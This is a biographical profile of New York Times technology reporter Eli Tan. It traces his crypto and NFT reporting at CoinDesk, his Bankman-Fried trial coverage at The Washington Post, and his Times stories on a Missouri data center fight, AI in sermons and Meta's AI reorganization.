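# Eli Tan: from crypto reporting to the New York Times technology desk

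## How did Eli Tan become a crypto reporter, and what did he cover at CoinDesk?

Eli Tan is a technology reporter for The New York Times in the San Francisco Bay Area. He began his career at CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site, where he wrote from mid-2021 to January 2023, through a boom in digital collectibles and into the slump that followed. He later reported on business for The Washington Post, then spent a year as a fellow at the Times before joining its technology staff in 2025 to cover Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

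### St. Olaf and Columbia

Tan was a senior at St. Olaf College in Minnesota in 2020-21. According to a profile published by the college, he arrived planning to major in economics, but a required first-year writing class drew him toward English. Mark Allister, an English professor, introduced him to the idea of writing professionally. Tan joined the student newspaper, The Olaf Messenger, at the start of his junior year with no journalism experience, and became its sports editor. His first articles, from autumn 2019, included pieces on a preseason basketball poll and the college's climbing wall.

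Accounts of his degree differ. His CoinDesk author page, *Eli Tan*, lists English. Ellen Pollock, the Times business editor, wrote "English and economics" in the staff memo announcing his new job, which Roush (2025) published in *NY Times taps Tan to cover Meta, Isaac to cover Silicon Valley*. St. Olaf College Athletics' *2021 Baseball Roster* lists only economics. A double major would be consistent with all three, though the roster may just show the major he originally planned.

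Tan's studies for a master's degree in journalism at Columbia University overlapped with his first reporting job, at CoinDesk. When he left CoinDesk, Talking Biz News, a trade site about business journalism, reported that he was still pursuing the degree. Pollock wrote that he did it "later," meaning after St. Olaf, and gave no years.

### The boom

At CoinDesk, Tan covered NFTs, gaming and the metaverse. An NFT, or non-fungible token, is a record of who owns a particular item, usually a digital image or a collectible. It is kept on a blockchain, a ledger of transactions that many computers maintain together. "Non-fungible" means that the tokens are not interchangeable the way dollar bills are. Web3 is the crypto industry's name for internet services built on blockchains and tokens. The metaverse meant shared virtual worlds where people would meet, play and buy things, an idea that crypto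 firms and Meta promoted around 2021 and 2022. All of this was new to most newsrooms. In April 2021, the Columbia Journalism Review's *Could NFTs help the media, or are they just a sideshow?* was still explaining to readers what an NFT was.

Two months later, by June 9, 2021, Tan was writing about them for CoinDesk, less than four weeks after his last college baseball game. In that day's story, Tan (2021) reported that Interactive Brokers, a brokerage with 1.33 million customer accounts, expected to offer crypto trading, and took the chairman's remarks from CNBC. Much of his other early work covered startup funding. The June headlines include $105 million for Stronghold Digital Mining, which burned waste coal to mine bitcoin, and $14 million for SynFutures, a crypto derivatives trading platform.

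By the end of 2021, Tan was covering larger deals and better-known companies for CoinDesk. In November and December he wrote about a $200 million raise by Hashed, a South Korean venture firm, and NFT projects from the National Football League and the Macy's Thanksgiving parade. He also covered a $21 million round for BetDEX, a sports betting startup. One of its two lead investors was FTX, the crypto exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried. FTX collapsed a year later, which changed what Tan wrote about.

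He went to Miami in December for the Art Basel festival, where the electronic musician deadmau5 and the rock band Portugal. The Man were selling a new song as one million NFTs and keeping it off the streaming services. Tan reported in CoinDesk's *How a Collection of 1M Music NFTs* (2021) that the plan was to sell 250,000 of them at the festival for $1.29 each. A representative of Mintbase, the marketplace handling the sale, told him it had listed 68,000 by that Thursday morning. Deadmau5 said in a statement that the point was for artists to gain control of their work, not to improve his own bank account. The story is typical of the coverage at the top of the market. Its facts are specific, but they came from the people selling the tokens, and it ran on the day the sale opened, before anyone could know how many fans would buy.

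Two months later, Tan covered a story that was harder to report, a withdrawn auction at Sotheby's. On February 23, 2022, the auction house was due to sell 104 CryptoPunks, pixelated portraits from a collection that the studio Larva Labs started in 2017, as a single lot with an estimate of $20 million to $30 million. Minutes before the sale, the seller, a collector who went by "0x650d," pulled the lot. Tan was in the building, and his photographs ran with the article. In *Sotheby's Withdraws Lot of 104 CryptoPunks Minutes Before Expected Auction*, Tan (2022) cited a Sotheby's representative for the withdrawal, and he updated the article through the evening. In the last and most important update, three sources, one of them a bidder at the auction house, said that the highest offer before the sale was $14 million, which was also the reserve, the lowest price the seller would accept.

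Tan reported that the cheapest CryptoPunk on the market that day was priced at $207,000. At that price, 104 of them would cost about $21.5 million, so the best offer was roughly a third below the cost of buying them individually. Some of that gap may be an ordinary bulk discount, and the seller, who had paid $7 million in July 2021, would have doubled the money even at $14 million. Still, the offer was an early sign, from people other than the seller, of weak demand at the expensive end of the market.

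### The slump, and the fall of FTX

Tan covered a wider range of subjects in 2022. That spring he wrote for CoinDesk about an NFT of the Ukrainian flag that raised $6.75 million for the country's war effort, and about the marketplace OpenSea barring Iranian users as talk of US sanctions grew. That summer he reported on Minecraft's ban on NFTs, which caused the token of one builder inside the video game to fall steeply. In the same weeks he reported the sale of a single CryptoPunk for $2.6 million.

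Tan began to cover theft regularly. Fortune carried five of his CoinDesk stories between June and September 2022, and two of them were about hackers. The first was about a hacker who broke into the chat server of the Bored Ape Yacht Club, one of the best-known NFT collections, and stole tokens worth $360,000. The second was about the actor Bill Murray, who raised 119.2 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, in a charity NFT auction on September 1. A hacker stole the ether, worth about $185,000, within hours.

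For CoinDesk's *Hacker Steals Bill Murray's Crypto After $185K NFT Charity Auction* (2022), Tan used public blockchain records, which showed the money leaving Murray's wallet from about 7 p.m., and Murray's team told him the rest. The hacker also went after the actor's own collection, which included two CryptoPunks and a Damien Hirst, and after 800 NFTs from the Bill Murray series. Project Venkman, the consultancy responsible for the wallet's security, ran a script that moved the NFTs to safety, but it could not save the money. A runner-up in the auction then sent the charity 120 ether to make up the loss. The loss was visible on the blockchain, but the account of the rescue deserves some caution because it came from the firm that was guarding the wallet.

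Tan's colleague Ian Allison wrote the biggest story in CoinDesk's history. On November 2, 2022, Allison (2022) reported in *Divisions in Sam Bankman-Fried's Crypto Empire Blur* on a private balance sheet from Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. Alameda had $14.6 billion of assets on paper, but much of that was FTT, a token that FTX itself had issued, so the value of Alameda's assets depended on confidence in FTX. The price of FTT plunged within days, the rival exchange Binance agreed to a rescue and backed out, and nine days after the article Bankman-Fried's companies filed for bankruptcy protection. The article exposed an existing weakness, though it clearly set the timing of the collapse. Allison and another colleague, Tracy Wang, won a George Polk Award for their FTX coverage, as CoinDesk (2023) announced. The crash also hurt CoinDesk's owner, Digital Currency Group, and forced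 it to sell the site, according to CJR's *The Lessons of Crypto Media* (2025). Bullish, the operator of a crypto exchange, bought CoinDesk in 2023 for close to $75 million.

After the collapse, Tan's own stories were about what remained of FTX. The exchange had advertised inside fortune cookies, and restaurants were still handing them out. One diner, Morgan Polikoff, told him that the slip read "There's a price to waiting," and called that ironic, given what waiting had cost FTX's customers.

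He also reported the closing of EmpireDAO, the "WeWork of Web3," a co-working space for Web3 companies at 190 Bowery in Manhattan. (A DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, is a group that pools money in crypto and makes decisions by members' votes.) EmpireDAO shut within months of opening and began looking for a new home. In March, CoinDesk (2022) had reported that its founders were in talks with a music studio and hoped to supply the software for co-working spaces around the world.

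On the last day of 2022, Tan wrote about Unsellable, a company launched the month before that bought worthless NFTs so their owners could claim the losses on their taxes. Investors can use a loss to offset taxable gains only after they sell the asset, and a worthless NFT otherwise has no buyers. In CoinDesk's *Tax-Loss Harvesting Platform Unsellable is Building 'The World's Largest Collection* (2022), Tan used blockchain records to count more than 9,300 purchases. One collector had paid about $65, plus network fees, to get rid of dozens of NFTs at once.

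The most expensive item in the pile was a cartoon skeleton that had sold for about $12,000 in January 2022. Tan put its current worth at $4,330. He seems to have just converted the old price in ether at the new exchange rate, which overstates the skeleton's value, since its owner had just sold it to a buyer of worthless NFTs.

### Owning what he covered

Unlike most financial newsrooms, CoinDesk let its journalists own crypto. It required them to disclose in their biographies any crypto holdings worth more than $1,000 (CoinDesk, 2022). Around the start of 2017, the threshold was $500, according to The Outline's *Everyone in the bitcoin media probably owns bitcoin*. On his author page, Tan disclosed that he held ether, SOL and AVAX (the currencies of the Solana and Avalanche blockchains), and "a few NFTs." He didn't give amounts or purchase dates, which the rule did not require.

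His holdings overlapped with his beat. BetDEX ran on Solana, and in late 2022 he covered a partnership between the International Chess Federation and Avalanche. CoinDesk's rules allowed this, and the crypto press argued throughout his time there about whether they should.

In *Should Crypto Journalists Own Crypto?* (Morris, 2021), CoinDesk columnist David Z. Morris, who had worked at Fortune under a ban on owning crypto, went through the arguments on both sides. He was most persuaded by the practical argument that people learn how crypto works by holding some, and that nobody would trust a reporter who covered Instagram without ever having used it. He was less persuaded by investor Lyn Alden's point that bitcoin had grown too large for any one article to move its price. Morris replied that this may be true of one biased reporter, but he questioned whether it holds for a whole press corps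 that owns crypto. He also granted that a ban benefits readers, because it leaves the writer with a professional reason to find facts and no private reason to push up a price. Michael Casey, CoinDesk's former chief content officer, told CJR that he invests in crypto, regards the technology as a net good for society, and sees no conflict at all.

Critics thought disclosure was too weak a remedy. David Gerard, who writes skeptically about the industry on his own site, objected in January 2022 that holdings under the threshold stayed hidden. He pointed to the Financial Times and Bloomberg, which bar reporters from owning what they write about unless an editor supervises. The researcher Molly White told CJR that a list of tokens gives an incomplete picture because there are other ways to have a stake. CoinDesk had just added one by offering some of its journalists, from 2022, a form of pay tied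 to the value of Digital Currency Group, one of the largest investors in crypto. It did not require individuals to disclose whether they had accepted. CoinDesk argued that trust comes from "having skin in the game," provided the company is open about the arrangement.

The critics have the stronger argument about NFTs. Alden defended owning only bitcoin, and she accepted that a journalist should not own a minor coin whose price an article could move. An NFT collection is a far smaller market than bitcoin. The disclosure on Tan's page would also read the same whether he held $1,100 of a token or $110,000. None of this is evidence that his holdings influenced his coverage, and the Sotheby's story, which reported a disappointing $14 million bid, was unlikely to help anyone who owned NFTs.

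His last CoinDesk story, *Web3 Builders Lose Dozens of High-Value NFTs in Back-to-Back Attacks*, ran on January 5, 2023, and covered two more thefts. A collector known as CryptoNovo lost ten NFTs, which the thief resold within 16 hours for about $618,000. An executive at RTFKT, an NFT company that Nike owned, fell for a phishing message and lost a collection that Tan valued at more than $140,000. Tan then left to finish his degree "before a new venture," he wrote in a tweet that Talking Biz News reprinted. He went on to The Washington Post, where he led coverage of Bankman-Fried's trial. In 2017, an editor there had told The Outline that the paper would not let a reporter who owned bitcoin write about it.

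## What did he report at The Washington Post and as a Times fellow?

Tan joined The Washington Post's business desk as a summer intern while studying for his master's degree at Columbia. According to St. Olaf College's *Discovering a passion for journalism at St. Olaf leads to internship*, Lori Montgomery, the Post's business editor, phoned him and asked what he would say if she offered him a job right then. The profile is undated, but Tan left CoinDesk in January 2023 and had a Post byline by October, so the internship was almost certainly in summer 2023. The Post often keeps its interns on, and Pollock later described him as a business reporter there.

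### The Bankman-Fried trial

That October, Sam Bankman-Fried went on trial in Manhattan over the collapse of FTX, the aftermath of which Tan had covered at CoinDesk. After a five-week trial, the jury deliberated for a few hours and convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts: two of wire fraud, four of conspiracy to commit fraud and one of conspiracy to commit money laundering.

In the staff memo that Roush published, Pollock wrote that Tan "led coverage" of the trial for the Post. Tan shared at least two bylines with his colleague Tory Newmyer and was listed first on both. The earlier story, from October 25, reported that Bankman-Fried would testify in his own defense. Buchalter's *Daniel C. Silva, Quoted in the Washington Post* (2023) reproduces a comment for that story from Silva, a former federal prosecutor, who could not see how Bankman-Fried would explain away what earlier witnesses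 had said.

The second story, *Bankman-Fried convicted on all charges after weeks-long criminal trial*, supported Silva's view. Tan and Newmyer wrote that the most damaging testimony had arguably come from Bankman-Fried himself. Under cross-examination, he claimed more than 140 times that he couldn't remember key details or his own statements. The prosecutor, Danielle Sassoon, confronted him with the interviews he had given after FTX failed. Four people from his inner circle had already testified against him, and their accounts matched one another and the documents.

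The verdict story also gave prosecutors' account of how the money went missing. In 2021 Bankman-Fried ordered Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm, Alameda, to spend $2 billion buying back Binance's stake in FTX. Ellison testified that she told him Alameda had only half that amount and would have to borrow the rest from FTX's customers. He told her to go ahead. That autumn he used customers' money again, for $3 billion of venture investments, though Ellison had warned that the spending could be ruinous if the crypto market fell. The defense portrayed him as a well-meaning, overwhelmed entrepreneur who trusted his deputies too much. Customers, investors and other victims lost nearly $10 billion.

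Tan's stories from the crypto boom had often relied on the people selling the tokens. At the trial, he could draw on sworn testimony that opposing lawyers were there to challenge.

### The fellowship

Tan told his old college that as a student he had imagined working for "a place like the New York Times or Washington Post." He had worked for both within about three years of graduating. The Times hired him through the Times Fellowship, a one-year newsroom job for early-career journalists. *NY Times accepting 2024-’25 fellowship applications* (Ahmed, 2023) reprinted the newspaper's announcement for the class that ran from June 2024 through May 2025. Fellows work full time and in person, and receive pay, benefits, training and a writing coach. Applications closed on December 1, 2023.

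Tan's dates fit that class. He was writing for the Times by October 2024, and in a July 2025 promotion memo Pollock described him as "until recently our fellow in San Francisco." His main editor, deputy technology editor Jim Kerstetter, said in the same memo that Tan had "a knack for telling stories" that explain "technology's impact on regular people." Such memos are bound to be kind, but Kerstetter named a particular strength, and it matches the two fellowship stories below, whose main characters are residents of a small town and members of the clergy.

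That year Tan also covered the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft and the delivery company DoorDash. Pollock listed "A.I.-fueled dating" among the technology subjects he explored and credited him with jumping on breaking news, including the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025.

### A data center in Peculiar, Missouri

In October 2024, Tan reported for The New York Times on a fight over a proposed data center in Peculiar, Missouri, a town of about 6,000 people south of Kansas City. Data centers are large buildings full of computers that run internet services and, increasingly, AI. His article, *A Rural Missouri Town Fights Big Tech, and Itself*, opens with residents praying beside their homes, in the wheat field where a technology company wanted to build the data center. Their prayer leader, Susan Wells, likened the residents to David facing Goliath.

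The technology company known as Goliath kept its real name secret from residents and worked through a developer, Diode Ventures. Diode's executives had met residents in July over wine slushies at the local winery, where they promised new jobs and more than a billion dollars in tax revenue, most of it for the school district. In return, they needed the land rezoned for industrial use. Data Center Dynamics' *Peculiar officials in Missouri remove data centers from ordinance* describes a $1.5 billion project on 504 acres, with up to seven buildings of 300,000 square feet each.

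Mayor Doug Stark wanted the project, which he had announced in January 2024. He later wrote on Facebook that it could have brought "hundreds of millions of dollars" to the city, schools, fire district and county. That was well below the developer's figure but still an enormous sum for Peculiar, where the police worked out of a former video store in a strip mall.

The Washington Post, Tan's previous employer, also reported from Peculiar that October, in an article that the Press Herald reprinted. Opponents told the Post that they feared for their water supply, electricity bills and home values. Bailey Shelton, who had worked two retail jobs to buy a house near the site with her husband, called it "our nest egg." Bobby Riley, who worked on the town's sewer lines, said that its water mains were only six inches wide. Diode said that electrical upgrades for the site would not raise residents'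 bills and that newer technology would limit the noise. No client had been named, so residents had little to check those assurances against.

Chad Buck, a wealthy homebuilder who lived nearby, drove to Nebraska with some neighbors to see data centers that Google and Meta had built there. He posted what they found on a Facebook page called "Don't Dump Data on Peculiar." The pictures of power lines and substations turned people against the project, including Stefanie Grunwald, who had at first supported it because she hoped it would pay for the police.

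Secrecy did at least as much damage as the plan itself. At a public meeting in August, the city administrator, Mickey Ary, confirmed that he and the mayor had signed nondisclosure agreements with Diode. Lewis (2026) recounts in *Peculiar Data Center*, a University of Michigan case study based largely on Tan's article, that the company at first met residents, sometimes in their own homes. When opposition did not soften, it began to meet only the mayor and the city administrator, in private. Buck told the Kansas City television station KSHB that his side was "probably not even against data centers, if they're done correctly" (Ledonne, *Peculiar reverses zoning for data center after cries from neighbors*).

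Peculiar had opened the way for the project by adding a definition of data centers to its zoning code and allowing them on light industrial land. Under pressure, the Board of Aldermen, the town's elected council, first called a temporary halt, which was to last until November 27, according to the North Cass Herald. After a meeting with shouting and accusations of misconduct, the planning commission split three to three on whether to remove the definition. On October 21 the aldermen voted unanimously to remove it, which meant data centers were no longer a permitted use and ended the project.

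The quarrel inside the town continued after the vote. In *Peculiar unanimously kills data center*, Bassett described the aldermen turning on the city's staff. One of them, Robert Wells, said staff had falsely compared data centers to computer manufacturing and left out how much water and power the centers need. Another, John Shatto, apologized to the audience. Patti DiPardo Livergood, a widow who lived across the street from the site and had failed to sell her house, accused Ary of complaining about her to her employer, a congressman, and Bassett wrote that Ary did not deny it.

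Stark blamed a "boisterous and ill-informed group" and complained that many of its members lived outside the city limits. The opposition's Facebook group did include people from elsewhere, among them an organizer from Indiana. News reports compared its nearly 1,000 members to a sixth of the town's population, but because some were outsiders, the comparison does not show how many residents opposed the project. All 13 people who spoke at the final hearing opposed it.

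Tan's article came out on October 29, eight days after the vote, when people in the area already knew the outcome. Its new reporting concerned the second half of the headline. Lewis relies on Tan for the near-clashes between the mayor and residents at town hall meetings, and for the loss of trust in elected officials that outlasted the project.

Lewis uses the story as a warning for the advanced nuclear power industry. She argues that a community can organize, win and still end up divided, and that new reactors may set off the same kind of conflict. The evidence from Peculiar supports this. It gives less support to her broader claim that technology companies will probably use their wealth and connections to undermine communities' control over their own affairs, since the company in Peculiar had both and still lost to residents who used yard signs and a Facebook page. Lewis suggests that poorer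 towns and communities of color may not do as well, which is plausible but can't be established from one town's experience.

By 2026, fights like this one were common. In a Gallup survey that March, seven in ten Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area. Iowa Public Radio's *Data center backlash unites some Missouri and Kansas towns against lawmakers* lists Peculiar among the earliest documented communities to defeat a data center through grassroots opposition. It also quotes Glenn Yoakum, who runs a farm feed store in the town, telling the New York Times, "You're not going to stop progress." Yoakum added that officials should at least get the town a good deal. Iowa Public Radio named neither the Times article nor its reporter, so the remark may come from Tan's story or from other Times coverage.

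### Rabbi Bot

Tan's other major fellowship story, *At the Intersection of A.I. and Spirituality*, was about AI in places of worship. The New York Times published it in January 2025, and other newspapers reprinted it. Pollock summed it up as a story about "how A.I. has changed the way pastors work," though most of the clergy in it were more cautious than that suggests.

The story opens at Congregation Emanu El, a synagogue in Houston, where the speakers played a sermon in Rabbi Josh Fixler's voice about what it means to be a neighbor in the age of artificial intelligence. Fixler then stepped up and told the congregation that the words were not his. The text had been generated by "Rabbi Bot," a chatbot he had made with a data scientist's help and trained on his old sermons, and delivered by an AI version of his voice. For the rest of the service, he asked the chatbot questions aloud, and it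 answered.

While Fixler was preparing the sermon, the chatbot proposed a line about itself, asking whether the commandment to love one's neighbor might extend to "the AI entities we create." Fixler told Tan that this took him aback. The sermon also included a quotation attributed to Maimonides, the medieval Jewish philosopher, that he never wrote. Chatbots often produce plausible false statements, known as hallucinations, and a casual listener would have taken this quotation as authentic. That is a serious fault in a sermon, because the congregation trusts the rabbi to know what the texts say. Fixler did not repeat the experiment.

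Jay Cooper, a pastor in Austin, Texas, had gone further in 2023. He used ChatGPT to generate an entire service, including a children's program and a four-verse song, and advertised it with posters of robots. The service attracted newcomers whom he described as "gamer types," and the song was the biggest success. He has not used AI to help write a sermon since, because he prefers to draw on his own experience. But he came away thinking that Christians should take seriously the question of whether God can speak through AI, even though many dislike it.

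Most of the religious leaders Tan interviewed accepted AI for research, marketing and similar work, but many objected to using it to write sermons. Some preachers used it to translate their livestreamed sermons in real time. Rabbi Oren Hayon, Fixler's colleague in Houston, regularly did research with a chatbot trained on 20 years of his own writings but had never let it write any part of a sermon.

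Their reasons for stopping there varied. Hayon said a sermon has to answer the pain and loss of people whom the rabbi knows from living among them, and that this work "can't be automated." Phil EuBank, a pastor in Menlo Park, California, compared AI to a "bionic arm" for his work in general, but found that in sermons it could be unsettling because it came so close to the real thing. Thomas Costello, a pastor in Honolulu, worried that pastors who hand over the writing don't get the years of practice that good sermons require.

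Costello's argument is the hardest of these to answer with better software. A more accurate chatbot would invent fewer quotations, and a more fluent one might not sound odd, but neither would give a young pastor the years of writing. The same argument applies in part to research, which most of the clergy considered safe. Hayon once photographed his bookshelf and asked his AI assistant which of the books he had not quoted lately. Before, he would have taken the books down and read through their indexes. He told Tan that he got his answer faster but was "a little sad" to have missed the reading.

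The enthusiasts in the story had products to sell. Kenny Jahng, who founded an AI education platform and runs a Facebook group of more than 6,000 church leaders interested in technology, considered the fears overblown. He argued that churches may need AI to reach young people as attendance falls, and he cited data showing that the youngest generations are more spiritually curious than their elders. But young people who are curious about religion may not want to hear about it from a chatbot, and the other entrepreneur in the story had figures that counted against Jahng's argument.

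Joe Suh, who attends EuBank's church, uploaded recordings of a longtime pastor's sermons to ChatGPT after the pastor left, and began asking it intimate questions about his own faith. He then founded Pastors.ai, which makes chatbots for church websites. At a church in Leesburg, Florida, the chatbot's first suggested question is about service times, and the next is "Why are my prayers not answered?" Suh told Tan that about 95 percent of users ask about things like service times. He expected that to change, but the figure was little evidence that people wanted spiritual advice from a chatbot.

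## What has he covered since joining the Times technology staff?

On July 8, 2025, Pollock announced in a memo, which Roush published, that Tan had joined the technology staff to cover Meta. He took over the beat from Mike Isaac, who became the paper's Silicon Valley correspondent, a wider role that included quick investigations, tech leaders' politics and mentoring new reporters.

Tan's latest documented assignment is Meta, and the most recent dated evidence of it is a January 2026 story about layoffs that he wrote with Isaac. Prowly, a database of journalists' contact details, lists about a dozen of his recent Times articles but gives no dates or co-authors, so he may have shared some of those bylines too.

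### Meta's AI team

Tan took over the beat just after Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had restarted the company's AI effort. In 2025 Meta invested more than $14 billion in Scale AI, a San Francisco start-up, and hired its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new lab for "superintelligence," or AI that far surpasses human abilities.

In an early story, Tan reported that the lab had discussed abandoning Behemoth, Meta's top open-source model, and developing a closed one instead. Outsiders can download and build on an open-source model, while a company keeps a closed model's workings private. The summary on sumi.news, a news aggregator, attributes the story to unnamed sources.

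That autumn, Tan covered the cost of the effort. Meta raised its forecast for 2025 spending to more than $70 billion and said heavy spending would continue in 2026 as it hired AI researchers and built data centers. By mid-2026, Meta planned to spend up to $145 billion on AI that year, nearly twice the 2025 figure, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026).

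Tan also covered the departure of Yann LeCun, who had led Meta's AI research since 2013 and had won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science. After the reorganization, LeCun reported to Wang, who was more than 35 years younger. LeCun left at the end of 2025 to launch his own start-up. He later told the Financial Times that Wang "learns fast" but had "no experience with research," and that his quest was "a dead end." LeCun had a new company to promote by then, but he was one of the few people in the dispute willing to criticize Wang by name.

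Tan's December 2025 story, *Meta's New A.I. Superstars Are Chafing Against the Rest of the Company*, described tension between the new team and two of Zuckerberg's longtime lieutenants, Chris Cox, the chief product officer, and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer. Wang led a group called TBD Lab, which worked apart from the rest of the company, next to Zuckerberg's office.

Cox and Bosworth wanted Wang's team to train Meta's new AI model on Instagram and Facebook data to improve the company's feeds and advertising. Wang wanted to catch up with the models of rivals such as OpenAI and Google before turning to products. According to Slashdot's summary, *Meta's New AI Superstars Are Chafing Against the Rest of the Company* (2025), researchers in the lab wanted to create "godlike" superintelligence and thought many Meta executives cared only about the social media business.

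Both positions made business sense. Advertising brings in nearly 98 percent of Meta's revenue, so even a small improvement there pays off quickly. But a company that keeps its best researchers busy with advertising may never catch up. On Slashdot, a technology forum, one reader wondered why a company that had spent more than $70 billion on virtual reality could not afford both. Another answered that the argument was about priorities, not money. A third said Meta had hired these researchers because it believed nobody else could do the same work, so it could not give half the job to another team.

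The Times learned indirectly that Wang had told people privately, in meetings that autumn, that he disagreed with Cox and Bosworth. The story also reported that Meta had recently asked Bosworth to move $2 billion to Wang's team from the following year's proposed budget for Reality Labs, the division for virtual reality, smart glasses and the metaverse. Meta disputed that claim.

One Slashdot reader criticized the article for leaving out "the elephant in the room," Zuckerberg himself. In the forum's summary, at least, he appears only as the man who hired Wang and has the office next door. The criticism is reasonable because Zuckerberg has near-absolute power over Meta and could have settled the argument at any time.

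Reality Labs did shrink a month later. On January 12, 2026, Isaac and Tan reported in *Meta Plans to Cut Around 10% of Employees in Reality Labs Business* that Meta would announce the layoffs that week. Their information came from three people familiar with the plans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta reportedly prepares new round of Reality Labs layoffs* (2026). The division had about 15,000 of Meta's 78,000 employees, so a 10 percent cut meant around 1,500 jobs. Bosworth had called a meeting for that Wednesday and urged his staff to attend in person.

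Bloomberg's *Meta Begins Job Cuts as It Shifts From Metaverse to AI Devices* (2026) confirmed the sources' account, reporting from an internal post by Bosworth that the layoffs began the next day. Bloomberg had also reported the planned cut that week, so the news was not exclusive to the Times. Tan had covered the metaverse at CoinDesk when Meta was promoting it, and was now covering the company's shift away from it.

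The layoffs do not settle the dispute over the $2 billion. Cutting 1,500 jobs would save that much in a year only if each job cost Meta more than $1.3 million. Bloomberg also reported a different use for the money, AI wearables and phone features instead of Wang's lab.

Strain inside Meta grew in 2026. That spring the company cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, and reassigned another 7,000 people. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) described engineers drafted to label data for AI training in a unit that employees called "the gulag," and a reorganization that Bosworth himself called "atrocious." In June, Meta suspended a program that recorded employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI, after private conversations and performance data became accessible to all staff. Wang was still chief AI officer in October, when he and Zuckerberg went on a podcast to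 recount the phone call that led to the lab. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) also reported that Meta's finance chief had warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms."

### Teenagers, dating and the rest of Meta

Two of Tan's stories from autumn 2025 were about teenagers on Instagram. One was about Instagram's introduction of parental controls for its AI chatbots and limits on the topics they could discuss with teenagers, including self-harm. The changes came amid growing concern about chatbots' effect on mental health. The other covered Instagram's plan to limit what teenagers see according to PG-13, the American film rating for material that may be unsuitable for children under 13. Those limits also applied to teenagers' conversations with chatbots.

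Both stories covered measures that Instagram had just announced, so no one could yet know whether they would protect teenagers. Courts soon considered Meta's earlier record. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found the company liable for the effects of social media addiction, one day after a New Mexico ruling that it had failed to protect minors. Meta appealed, The Straits Times reported.

In *Facebook Dating Is a Surprise Hit for the Social Network*, Tan reported that the free service had 21 million users, more than the dating app Hinge. He also returned to AI in dating, which he had covered as a fellow. In that story, he reported that several apps were adding AI matchmakers so that people would not have to swipe through so many profiles.

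Another story was about a Facebook group that shared information about agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, or ICE, the agency that carries out deportations. Meta removed the group for "violating our policies against coordinated harm." Tan also reported that Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, had restructured their philanthropy, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, so that an organization called Biohub would lead its work on AI and scientific research.

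### Outside the beat

Tan also wrote features unrelated to Meta. *The Best Baseball Team Behind Bars* was about the San Quentin Giants, a team of prisoners in California. Their play impressed opponents, and Tan, a former college baseball player, asked whether it would also impress the parole board that would decide on their release. Another feature was about dairy cows that wear high-tech collars. Farmers use the collars' data to keep the cows happier and get more milk from them.
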